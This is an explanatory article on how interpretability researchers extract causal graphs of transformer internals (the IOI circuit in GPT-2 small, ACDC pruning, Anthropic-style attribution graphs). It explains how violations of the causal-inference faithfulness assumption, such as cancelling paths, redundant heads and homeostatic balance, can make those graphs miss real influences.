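# How failures of faithfulness mislead causal graphs of neural network internals

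## Graphs of a network's internal concepts and how they are made

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. They interfere with one part, record what changes in later parts, and draw the results as a causal graph, a directed graph without cycles whose arrows (edges) show which variables directly influence which others. The variables may be components of the network or concepts that researchers think they have located in its activations, such as "this name has already appeared" or "the answer is a sport".

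An arrow from A to B means that A influences B, and a missing arrow means that it does not. People rely on missing arrows when they conclude that a behaviour does not depend on some concept. But inferring that A has no influence because nothing changed when A was removed requires an assumption that the causal-inference literature calls faithfulness, which is that every causal influence produces a measurable dependence. Trained networks can violate this assumption in several ways, including paths with opposing effects, redundant components, and components that change their output when another is removed. How badly these violations distort a graph depends on how it was made.

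### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position in the text. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it.

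Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the computing. Attention heads move information between positions. One part of a head's weights, called query-key or QK, determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and another, called output-value or OV, determines what it copies from them. MLP layers work on one position at a time and consist of many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers number heads by layer and then by place within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

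After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to be predicted next. When a task has one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, researchers usually track the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the effects of most interventions add up roughly linearly in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and understate them elsewhere.

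Single neurons represent concepts poorly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features, though far from all, match something a person can name. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the interpreter's own procedure learns the features that serve as the graph's nodes, so a graph of features may mean more to a reader than a graph of neurons but depend more on how researchers made the dictionary.

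### A graph that is known and a graph that is inferred

Every neural network has a complete causal graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, identifies it with the computation graph, which includes every calculation the network performs and what feeds into what. The code and weights specify this graph exactly, but it is far too big to read. Even at the coarse level of attention heads and MLP layers, the graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Researchers therefore build a much smaller extracted graph of the components or features that seem to matter for one behaviour.

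A missing edge in the computation graph means that the architecture prevents one component from influencing another, as with a head in layer 9 and a head in layer 3. In the extracted graph, researchers infer a missing edge from measurements, usually between two parts of the network that the architecture does connect. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so a late component can read what any earlier one wrote, and almost every component is connected to almost everything downstream.

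Even the computation graph can be drawn in different ways. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the choice of nodes and connections determines which influences count as direct. If the graph leaves out the MLP layers, an influence that runs from one attention head to another through an MLP counts as direct.

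### Ablation, total effects and direct effects

The basic experiment is ablation, which replaces an activation with another value to see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the average over many inputs, or the value that the same component takes on a different input. Zero is the easiest choice and the crudest, since later components may depend on the activation's usual average. Using the average removes only what varies between inputs. Conmy and colleagues prefer the value from another input because, they argue, zeros and averages push the network into states it would never reach by itself. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that replacing an activation with its average is quite different from trying many replacement values and averaging their effects.

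The choice of replacement activations can determine whether a method finds the right graph. Conmy and colleagues tested their method on two tiny transformers whose algorithms they knew because a compiler had built them. The method did poorly when it used activations from other inputs, but recovered the graph perfectly when it used zeros. The direction of the swap also matters. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a normal run, while denoising restores a normal activation in a corrupted run, and the two can identify different components.

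An ablation can measure a direct effect or a total effect, depending on which other nodes are allowed to change in response. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains this with three nodes, where A acts on B both directly and through C. The total effect is the change in B when A changes and C responds. The direct effect is the change in B when only the value B receives from A changes and C stays as it was. For example, if one extra unit of A adds 3 to B directly and 1 to C, and each extra unit of C subtracts 1 from B, the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 2.

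*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that ablating a node is the same as ablating every edge that leaves it at once, whereas ablating one edge changes the input to a single downstream node. Node ablation therefore measures total effects, while edge ablation isolates the effect of one connection.

### Pruning components, and the IOI circuit

Circuit discovery is the oldest of the three common ways to extract a graph. It starts with the whole computation graph and removes whatever seems unnecessary for the behaviour, leaving a smaller graph called a circuit.

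The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

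Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but along one chosen route out of one head they substituted the activations from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference changed, that route carried something needed for the task. They looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, meaning through no other attention head, though possibly through MLPs. They then looked for heads that feed those heads, and so on towards the input.

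The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and previous token heads and induction heads produce the same signal by another route. S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S is for the sentence's subject, John) then carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it directs the attention of the name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

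The other two classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower their logits, so cutting these heads' path to the output improves the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers together to check that they had missed no copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now moved the name instead. The researchers picked the eight with the largest direct influence after the knockout and named them backup name movers. These eight do not normally move the name, so tracing the intact network had not revealed that they could. The researchers guessed that dropout, a training method that switches parts off at random, had made the network robust to missing parts.

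This took a lot of manual work, which Conmy and colleagues partly automated with an algorithm called ACDC. It visits the nodes from output to input. At each node, it replaces the value carried by each incoming edge in turn with the value from a corrupted prompt, then measures how much further the output distribution moves from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

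An edge in such a graph represents a direct connection between two components, but its score is measured at the network's output. Readers take a present edge to mean that the receiving component uses what the sending component writes, and that this matters for the task. An absent edge means only that removing it worsened the score by less than the threshold, given the edges the algorithm had already removed, though readers tend to conclude that the connection plays no part. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, changing the order in which the algorithm tested edges changed the result.

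In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models with a simple copying task and extracted 75 circuits, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits did the same computation but had different edges, even when the researchers repeated the extraction under the same conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the algorithm samples one subgraph from a set of equally good ones, so an edge missing from one circuit may appear in another.

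### Ablating one feature and recording the rest

The second procedure drops the output and asks how features affect each other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied it to two transformers that take in gene activity from single cells instead of text. The recipe is short:

1. Run the network normally on a cell and store the activations at every layer.
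2. Use a sparse autoencoder to express one layer's activations as features, set one feature to zero, and put the altered activations back.
3. Run all the later layers again from that point.
4. Record how much every later feature has changed.
5. Repeat over 200 cells, and draw an edge wherever the average change exceeds half a standard deviation and more than 70% of the cells move in the same direction.

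For Geneformer, one of the models, 120 source features produced 52,116 edges. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) later applied the same thresholds to all 4,065 regularly active features of a single layer, using 20 cells.

When the source is removed, everything between it and the target is free to respond, so each edge is a total effect. Kendiukhov describes a cascade in which a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 drives one in layer 5, which in turn drives a cell-division feature in layer 17. There is also an edge straight from layer 0 to layer 17, which Kendiukhov takes as evidence of a "skip connection" that bypasses the middle. The procedure can't show this, because a plain chain from 0 to 5 to 17 would produce the same three edges. Kendiukhov also labels an edge "inhibitory" when removing the source *lowers* the target, though such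 a drop would ordinarily mean that the source was supporting the target.

A missing edge means that the earlier feature's total effect on the later one was too small or too inconsistent to pass two thresholds that Kendiukhov calls "somewhat arbitrary". The earlier feature may still affect the later one. For example, a feature that raised its target in 60% of cells and lowered it in the other 40% would have no edge to that target, however strong its effect in each cell.

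### Attribution graphs

The third procedure calculates its edges instead of testing them one at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed it at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict an MLP layer's output using sparse features. They then substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers to get a replacement model. This model is a rough copy of the original. The best version for an 18-layer test model produced the same next token in about half of the test cases. So for each prompt they study, they add correction terms, which appear in the graph as error nodes, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the real model. The replacement model's outputs then exactly match the real model's on that prompt.

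The freezing also makes the interactions between features linear. Each edge has a signed weight equal to the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its input. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball-related features have positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative edges to the logit for "football". Each edge represents a direct effect, while influence that passes through other features appears as a path of several edges. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes graphs of this kind. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds similar graphs from ordinary MLP neurons.

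An edge in the graph describes the replacement model's behavior on one prompt, so it is a hypothesis about the real network. Ameisen and colleagues tested these hypotheses by ablating features in the real network. The influence scores from their graphs correlated with the measured effects at 0.72. The two models agreed reasonably well one layer after an intervention, but much less in later layers.

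An edge can be missing from a graph even when one feature directly influences another. Full graphs run to millions of edges, so researchers prune them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for instance, keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit, and then the edges that account for 95% of what remains. Graphs also omit features that were inactive on the prompt, even if the output depended on their being inactive. Freezing attention hides any influence that works by changing where a head attends. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. They suspected that it acts through attention patterns, which their method leaves out. A 2025 follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds attributions for attention patterns.

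### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

The causal-inference and interpretability literatures use the term "faithfulness" differently. In causal inference, it is an assumption about the world. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, describe it as the requirement that causally linked variables be statistically dependent. A version for experiments, intervention faithfulness, assumes that intervening on a variable changes everything downstream of it.

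Circuit researchers mostly use "faithfulness" to mean a test score for how closely the extracted graph, run by itself, reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. "Circuit fidelity" is a less confusing name. Wang and colleagues compute it by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing logit differences. Their IOI circuit falls 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it keeps 87% of the performance. Ameisen and colleagues' "mechanistic faithfulness" is stricter because it also measures whether the replacement model responds to interventions as the real one does. Circuit fidelity depends heavily on the details of the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common practice of keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component, instead of only the edges the algorithm chose, can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

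A graph can have high fidelity and still be missing arrows. Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler IOI circuit that leaves out all the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's.

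## The Markov condition and faithfulness defined

An arrow is missing from a graph only if the true causal graph contains it. Causal-inference researchers usually define the true graph with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term that covers every influence the model leaves out. The noise terms must be independent of one another. The true graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents.

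The randomness in a neural network's features comes from the inputs, since the same input always produces the same activations. A feature's noise term therefore represents variation between inputs that reaches the feature through paths outside the graph.

The following model has three variables, which could be features in three successive layers:

- X1 = N1
- X2 = 0.8·X1 + N2
- X3 = 0.4·X1 − 0.5·X2 + N3

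N1, N2 and N3 are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph has three arrows: X1→X2, X2→X3 and X1→X3.

One extra unit of X1 directly adds 0.4 to X3. It also adds 0.8 to X2, which subtracts 0.4 from X3 because each unit of X2 subtracts 0.5. The total effect of X1 on X3 is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Substituting the equation for X2 into the equation for X3 gives X3 = −0.5·N2 + N3, which does not contain X1. More generally, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) show in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that a direct arrow of strength −αβ exactly cancels an indirect route whose two steps have strengths α and β.

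X1 is a direct cause of X3 but not a total cause under the definitions in Zhang and Spirtes's *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*. They define a direct cause relative to a chosen set of variables because the test for one holds the other variables in the set fixed.

### D-separation

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are independent given a third variable if this holds among cases where the third has the same value. D-separation is the rule for working out which independencies a graph implies.

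A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the middle of a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides of it point into it. A set of variables S blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path contains a non-collider that is in S;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S.

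S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

In the chain A→B→C, B is not a collider, so the path is open until S includes B. The fork A←B→C works the same way. In A→B←C, B is a collider, so the path is blocked until S includes B. Suppose A and C are tosses of two fair coins and B records whether they match. One toss gives no information about the other, but anyone who knows B can work out either toss from the other.

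No set of variables can d-separate two variables joined by an arrow, because the arrow is itself a path with no variable in between that could block it. An arrow joins every pair of variables in the three-variable model, so its graph implies no independencies.

### The Markov condition

A graph and a probability distribution satisfy the Markov condition if each variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables not downstream of it) given its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives two equivalent statements. One is that any two variables d-separated by a set of variables S are independent given S. The other is that the joint probability of all the variables equals the product of each variable's probability given its parents.

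Zhang and Spirtes illustrate the Markov condition with a medical example from 1976. Birth control pills raise the level of a clotting chemical in the blood, which can cause thrombosis. They also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The graph has arrows from the pill to the chemical and to pregnancy, and from both of these to thrombosis. By the Markov condition, once a doctor knows a woman's chemical level and whether she is pregnant, learning whether she takes the pill gives no further information about her risk of thrombosis.

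According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pearl and Verma proved that the true graph of a structural causal model satisfies the Markov condition if the graph has no cycles and the model's noise terms are independent. A graph drawn by a researcher may still violate the condition because it is missing an arrow or omits a common cause of two of its variables.

Under the Markov condition, if two variables are dependent, then one influences the other or something else influences both. But a researcher who assumes only this condition can never justify leaving an arrow out of a graph, even between independent variables. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independencies, so it satisfies the condition whatever the data look like.

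### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. The textbook *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, defines a distribution and a graph as faithful to each other if the independencies in the distribution are exactly those that follow from the Markov condition. Under both assumptions, two variables are independent given a set of variables S if and only if S d-separates them.

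Only one part of faithfulness, called adjacency faithfulness, matters for missing arrows. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) describe it in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*: if two variables have an arrow between them, they are dependent given any set of other variables. A researcher who assumes this and finds two variables independent given even one such set can conclude that there is no arrow between them.

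In the three-variable model, the step gives the wrong answer. X1 and X3 have a covariance of 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0, which means independence for normally distributed variables like these, yet an arrow runs from X1 to X3. Every other pair is dependent, and all three pairs are dependent given the remaining variable, so this independence is the model's only violation of faithfulness.

Someone who had only recorded data and did not know which variable came first could not discover the mistake. The collider X1→X2←X3 implies that X1 and X3 are independent but become dependent given X2, which matches the data exactly. Marx and colleagues therefore call this kind of failure undetectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological principle, under which researchers should prefer the collider because it explains the independence that the true graph only permits.

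Some cancellations can be detected. Suppose the pill's two effects on thrombosis balance exactly, so that the pill and thrombosis are independent. This suggests that the chemical and pregnancy are colliders between them. But if they were colliders, the pill and thrombosis would become dependent given both, and instead they remain independent. No graph is faithful to this pattern, so a researcher can at least tell that something is wrong.

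Faithfulness can also fail without any opposing paths. In the coin example, each coin influences whether the two match, yet each coin is independent of the match, because the chance of a match is one half whichever way that coin lands. Marx and colleagues use a noisy version of this example. All three variables look unrelated when tested in pairs, although the graph has two arrows.

If the order of the variables is known, faithfulness is not always necessary. The encyclopedia sets out a theorem of Pearl's in which the order, the Markov condition and an assumption weaker than faithfulness, called minimality, are enough to identify the graph. Minimality means that deleting any arrow would break the Markov condition. The three-variable model satisfies it. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) make the same point in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, using a three-variable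 model with letters for coefficients. A researcher who knows the order only has to check whether each variable still depends on each earlier one, given the other earlier ones.

The network's layers give the order of the variables, which rules out the collider because X3 comes after X2 and cannot influence it. But Pearl's theorem also requires that every combination of values be possible and that the graph omit no common causes. The second requirement is hard to guarantee because an extracted graph omits most of the network. Interpretability researchers mostly intervene on the network instead of relying on the theorem.

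### What single interventions show

In a structural causal model, an intervention replaces a variable's equation. A hard intervention, such as ablation, sets the variable from outside and cuts it off from its parents. The table shows how interventions on the three-variable model change each variable's average.

| Intervention | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise X1 by 1 | +1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Raise X2 by 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
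| Raise X3 by 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Hold X2 fixed and raise X1 by 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.4 |

A researcher who intervenes on one variable at a time sees only the first three rows. Changing X1 changes X2 but not X3, and changing X2 changes X3. Drawing an arrow for each response gives the chain X1→X2→X3, which omits the true graph's direct arrow from X1 to X3.

The missing arrow leads to a wrong prediction about ablation. In the chain, X1 can affect X3 only through X2, so ablating X2 should make X3 independent of X1. But setting X2 to zero changes the equation for X3 to X3 = 0.4·X1 + N3, so X3 now depends on X1, which it did not before the ablation.

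The chain also violates the Markov condition, which makes the mistake detectable. The chain implies that X1 and X3 are independent given X2. But among inputs with the same value of X2, the contribution of X2 to X3 is constant, so X1 influences X3 only through its direct effect. The correlation between X1 and X3 given X2 is about 0.30. Uhler and colleagues' formulas for this kind of model show that the dependence disappears only if the direct coefficient, here 0.4, is zero.

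The faithfulness failure in the true graph has thus produced a Markov failure in the extracted graph. Testing X1 and X3 alone can't reveal the faithfulness failure, but the Markov failure is detectable in recorded activations without further interventions. About a hundred inputs would normally be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.30 from zero. The test can't establish which arrow is missing, because an omitted common cause of X1 and X3 could also make them dependent given X2.

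### Faithfulness for interventions

Mazaheri and colleagues describe the outcome of an intervention by its change set, which contains every variable whose probability distribution changes. In the three-variable model, the change set is {X1, X2} for an intervention on X1, {X2, X3} for one on X2, and {X3} for one on X3.

The definition refers to the whole distribution because an average can stay the same while the distribution changes. Replacing X2 with its average value, 0, on every input leaves the average of X3 at 0 but reduces the variance of X3 from 1.25 to 1.16. A researcher who compared only averages would conclude that X2 has no effect on X3.

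A change set can contain only the target of the intervention and its descendants. Mazaheri and colleagues call this intervention locality and treat it as the interventional counterpart of the Markov condition. Like the Markov condition, it follows from the definition of a structural causal model, since an intervention alters only one equation. Barring measurement error, if B responds to an intervention on A, then B is downstream of A. Drawing a conclusion from the absence of a response requires a further assumption, and there are two main candidates.

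Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024) introduced **intervention faithfulness** in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, as an assumption for experiments such as large gene-perturbation screens. Given a measure of distance between probability distributions and a threshold ε, a system is ε-interventionally faithful if intervening on one variable shifts the distribution of another by more than ε exactly when a directed path leads from the first to the second. Under this assumption, a variable that doesn't respond is not downstream of the variable the researcher changed, so no arrow runs from the changed variable to it.

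The three-variable model violates this assumption at every threshold, because intervening on X1 does not shift the distribution of X3 at all, even though two paths lead from X1 to X3. The violation is also detectable from the change sets. Under intervention faithfulness, if X1 moves X2 and X2 moves X3, then X1 must move X3, so no graph could produce these three change sets. In a real experiment, however, a researcher could easily attribute the missing response to weak effects, because two steps of strength 0.3 multiply to 0.09, which may be too small to pass the threshold.

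Chevalley and colleagues also consider a weaker setting, in which intervening on a variable noticeably affects only its children, the variables to which it has a direct arrow. They note that this covers some cases where paths cancel. It doesn't cover X1 and X3, because X3 is a child of X1 and still doesn't respond. They were mainly trying to recover the order of the variables, which the two visible responses already reveal. For a neural network, researchers already know the order.

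Mazaheri and colleagues use a weaker condition, **intervention-immediacy faithfulness**. They call B a "most immediate child" of A if the arrow from A to B is the only directed path between them. Such a child must respond when A changes, since no other path could cancel the effect. A child that A also reaches by a longer path need not respond. Every variable with children has at least one most immediate child, so intervening on that variable always produces some response.

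The full assumption also covers experiments in which a researcher holds other variables fixed with hard interventions. Fixing a variable removes the paths that run through it, so a child that had several paths from A may be left with only one. Under the assumption, the child then responds to A. Mazaheri and colleagues record these responses in a conditional change set, which contains the variables whose distributions change when the researcher also intervenes on A while keeping the existing interventions in place.

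In the three-variable model, X2 is a most immediate child of X1, and X3 is a most immediate child of X2. X2 responds to X1 and X3 responds to X2, as the assumption requires. X3 is not a most immediate child of X1, because X1 reaches it by two paths, so its failure to respond to X1 does not violate the assumption. Holding X2 fixed leaves only the direct arrow from X1 to X3. X3 must then respond, and the last row of the table shows that it does, by 0.4.

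Mazaheri and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a version of their assumption based on averages holds at strength λ exactly when every arrow's coefficient is at least λ in absolute value. The three-variable model therefore satisfies it for any λ up to 0.4. The assumption does not constrain the sum of several paths, so opposing paths cannot make it fail.

It can still fail in nonlinear systems. Each coin has only one path to the match, so the match is a most immediate child of both coins. But forcing either coin to land heads leaves the chance of a match at one half, so these interventions reveal neither arrow.

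Interpretability researchers can get around this problem by running the same input with and without the intervention, which biologists usually cannot do. Turning over one coin always changes whether the coins match, sometimes from yes to no and sometimes from no to yes, so the average change is zero but the average *size* of the change is not. Kendiukhov's same-direction rule would discard such an effect. Comparing individual inputs does not help with X1 and X3, because the intervention leaves X3 unchanged on every input.

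### Why interventions are not enough

Intervening on X1 rules out some explanations that recorded data cannot. If X3 changes in response, the reason can't be a common cause of the two or an effect of X3 on X1. But if X3 does not change, either X1 has no influence on it or X1 influences it along several paths whose effects add up to zero. Testing more inputs or making a larger change to X1 would not distinguish these two cases, since the total effect is zero for a change of any size.

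Single interventions can fail to distinguish a chain from the full graph even when no effects cancel. Mazaheri and colleagues compare A→B→C with the same chain plus an arrow from A to C. In both graphs, A moves B and C, and B moves C. For example, with a direct coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.4 in the three-variable model, X1's total effect on X3 is −0.3, but the change sets are the same as for a chain. A researcher who knew the system was linear could multiply 0.8 by −0.5, get −0.4 instead of −0.3, and infer the direct arrow from the discrepancy. This calculation generally doesn't work for a nonlinear network.

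To detect the direct arrow, a researcher has to change X1 while holding X2 fixed. Mazaheri and colleagues build an algorithm on such experiments. The intervention on X2 must be hard. A soft intervention, such as adding a constant to an activation to steer a model, changes a variable but leaves its parents' influence in place. If a researcher adds 2 to X2 on every input, a unit increase in X1 still raises X2 by 0.8, and the two effects on X3 still cancel.

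The researcher also has to know about X2. If the extracted graph contained only X1 and X3, there would be no other variable to hold fixed. By Zhang and Spirtes' definition, X1 would then not be a direct cause of X3 relative to those two variables, and the graph would correctly have no arrow. But anyone who later ablated X2 would find that X3 responds to X1.

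## The argument that violations should be rare

In the three-variable model, X1 has no total effect on X3 because its indirect effect (0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4) exactly cancels its direct effect of 0.4. If the direct effect were 0.41, the total effect would be 0.01 and the model would be faithful. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is so unlikely that researchers can ignore it.

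### The measure-zero theorem

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved the theorem behind this defence for linear models with normally distributed noise. Meek's *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995) proved it for discrete variables.

Let a be the coefficient of X1→X2, b that of X2→X3, and c that of the direct arrow X1→X3. X1 and X3 are independent only if c + ab = 0. The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a curved surface inside the cube of all possible values, and a surface has no volume. Meek shows that every independence not implied by the graph also requires some polynomial in the parameters to equal zero. A finite graph has finitely many such independencies, so all these surfaces together still have no volume. If the parameters come from a smooth distribution, meaning one that gives zero probability to sets without volume, the probability of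 an unfaithful model is therefore zero.

Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, give the most general version so far, extending the zero-volume result to a much wider family of distributions. For models of unrestricted form, where volume has no standard definition, they prove that the faithful models are "open and dense", which means that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful model faithful, while a small enough change never makes a faithful model unfaithful. Their results also cover graphs that omit some variables, as extracted graphs do. But an open and dense set isn't necessarily large. Boeken and colleagues mention an example that covers only half the length of the interval from 0 to 1.

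The mathematics is sound, but it justifies leaving arrows out of a neural network's causal graph only if exact independence is the only thing that can mislead us, nothing has selected the weights to make effects cancel, and each variable has some noise of its own.

### Near-cancellation

Circuit researchers do not check whether an effect is exactly zero. ACDC and Kendiukhov's procedure both use thresholds, so they can lose an arrow when two paths *nearly* cancel. Near cancellation has a probability well above zero. Meek noted in the original paper that the interesting problems in learning from real data concern near violations.

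The three-variable model gives a sense of how often this could happen. Suppose a, b and c are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Say that an arrow matters if the direct coefficient c is larger than 0.1 in size, and that a researcher misses it if the total effect c + ab is smaller than 0.1 in size. The calculation has three steps:

1. Let v be the size of the indirect effect ab. Its probability density is −ln v, so small indirect effects are more common than large ones.
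2. To miss an arrow that matters, c must have the opposite sign to ab, exceed 0.1 in size, and be within 0.1 of v in size. The range of c that meets these conditions has length L(v), which is v when v is below 0.2, 0.2 when v is between 0.2 and 0.9, and 1.1 − v when v is above 0.9.
3. Since c is uniform over an interval of length 2, the probability of a miss for a given v is L(v)/2. Averaging over v gives ∫₀¹ ½·L(v)·(−ln v) dv ≈ 0.069.

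The direct coefficient exceeds 0.1 in 90% of draws, so the researcher misses 0.069/0.9, or about 7.6%, of the arrows that matter. Even among arrows with direct coefficients above 0.5, the researcher misses about 3%. Lowering the threshold for the total effect to 0.01 reduces the 7.6% to about 0.7%. The share of missed arrows falls roughly in proportion to the threshold and is zero only at a threshold of zero.

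The true share in a trained network could be higher or lower, because its effects may not be uniform and there may be more than two paths.

### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proposed a stricter assumption that rules out near-cancellation. A model is λ-strongly faithful if, whenever a set S fails to d-separate two variables, their correlation given S is greater than λ in absolute value. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness.

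Researchers needed a stricter version of faithfulness because, under the ordinary version, an algorithm may eventually find the right graph, but nobody can say how much data it needs. If the order of the variables is unknown, a model without a given effect can produce almost the same data as a model in which that effect is substantial.

Zhang and Spirtes also consider a milder assumption, under which a small correlation means that the direct effect is small but not necessarily zero. They suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something like this when they drop statistically insignificant variables from a regression. Readers of a pruned circuit make a similar assumption when they treat a missing edge as a negligible influence.

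Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds on the share of parameter space that strong faithfulness excludes. Ruling out correlations up to λ thickens each surface into a slab with nonzero volume, and large graphs have a great many surfaces. The bounds cover graphs of three shapes, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The last column of the table gives these bounds for p = 10 variables and λ = 0.01.

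| Shape of the graph | Lower bound on the excluded share | Ten variables, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) | 9% |
| Single loop, ignoring the arrows' directions | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2) | 37% |
| One variable influences p − 2 others, which all influence a last one | 1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)) | over 99.9% |

The last shape most resembles a layer of a neural network, where many components read the same signal and write to the same place.

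Uhler and colleagues also simulated random graphs with ten variables. With an average of two neighbours per variable, about 90% of the models violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.01, and about 70% did at λ = 0.001. Some of these violations come from weak arrows, so the researchers repeated the simulations with only strong coefficients. This greatly reduced the violations in trees but made hardly any difference in graphs of the last shape, whose many parallel paths can cancel even when every arrow is strong.

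These percentages exaggerate the problem for interpretability. A model counts as a violation if even one of its many correlations is too small. Some of those correlations are conditioned on variables further downstream, and a researcher who knows the order of the layers has no reason to test them. The 7.6% figure is more relevant because it concerns the total effect, which ablating a single component measures.

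### Violations at realistic sample sizes

Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, studied nonlinear systems. They generated data from small random graphs, using a randomly initialised neural network to compute each variable from its parents and adding normal noise. For each dataset, they estimated λ as the correlation threshold that best distinguished d-separated pairs of variables from the others. With six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the systems were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

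They then tested whether low values of λ make graphs harder to recover. They created 90 datasets with five variables each and scored every possible graph, using networks of the same architecture as those that generated the data. This removed search errors and kept modelling errors as small as possible. The method found the right graph, or one that implies the same independencies, for 26 datasets with 250 samples, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. Even with 8,000 samples, it got almost a quarter of the edges wrong on average. The datasets it solved with 20 samples had a λ of around 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 were all below 0.05.

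Olko and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is likely to fail at any reasonable sample size. Exact independence is improbable in their systems too, so they mean that some dependencies will be too weak to detect. Their task was also harder than that of interpretability researchers, because their method used only recorded data and was not given the order of the variables.

### Selection for balance

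The measure-zero theorem assigns zero probability to cancellation only if the parameters come from a smooth distribution. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, discusses cases where that assumption seems wrong. In one, due to the philosopher Daniel Steel, city planners improve the roads but expect people to drive faster and have more fatal accidents, so they hire just enough extra police to offset the increase. If they succeed, the better roads have no net effect on deaths, even though they affect deaths through both driving speed and policing.

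Homeostasis, in which a system keeps some quantity steady, produces similar cases without a planner. Hot weather makes people sweat, which keeps their body temperature nearly constant. Many proteins repress the gene that encodes them, which steadies the amount of that protein in the cell. *When Dependence Disappears* quotes the philosopher Holly Andersen's argument that the parameters of such systems are "disproportionately likely to be centered around the balanced values".

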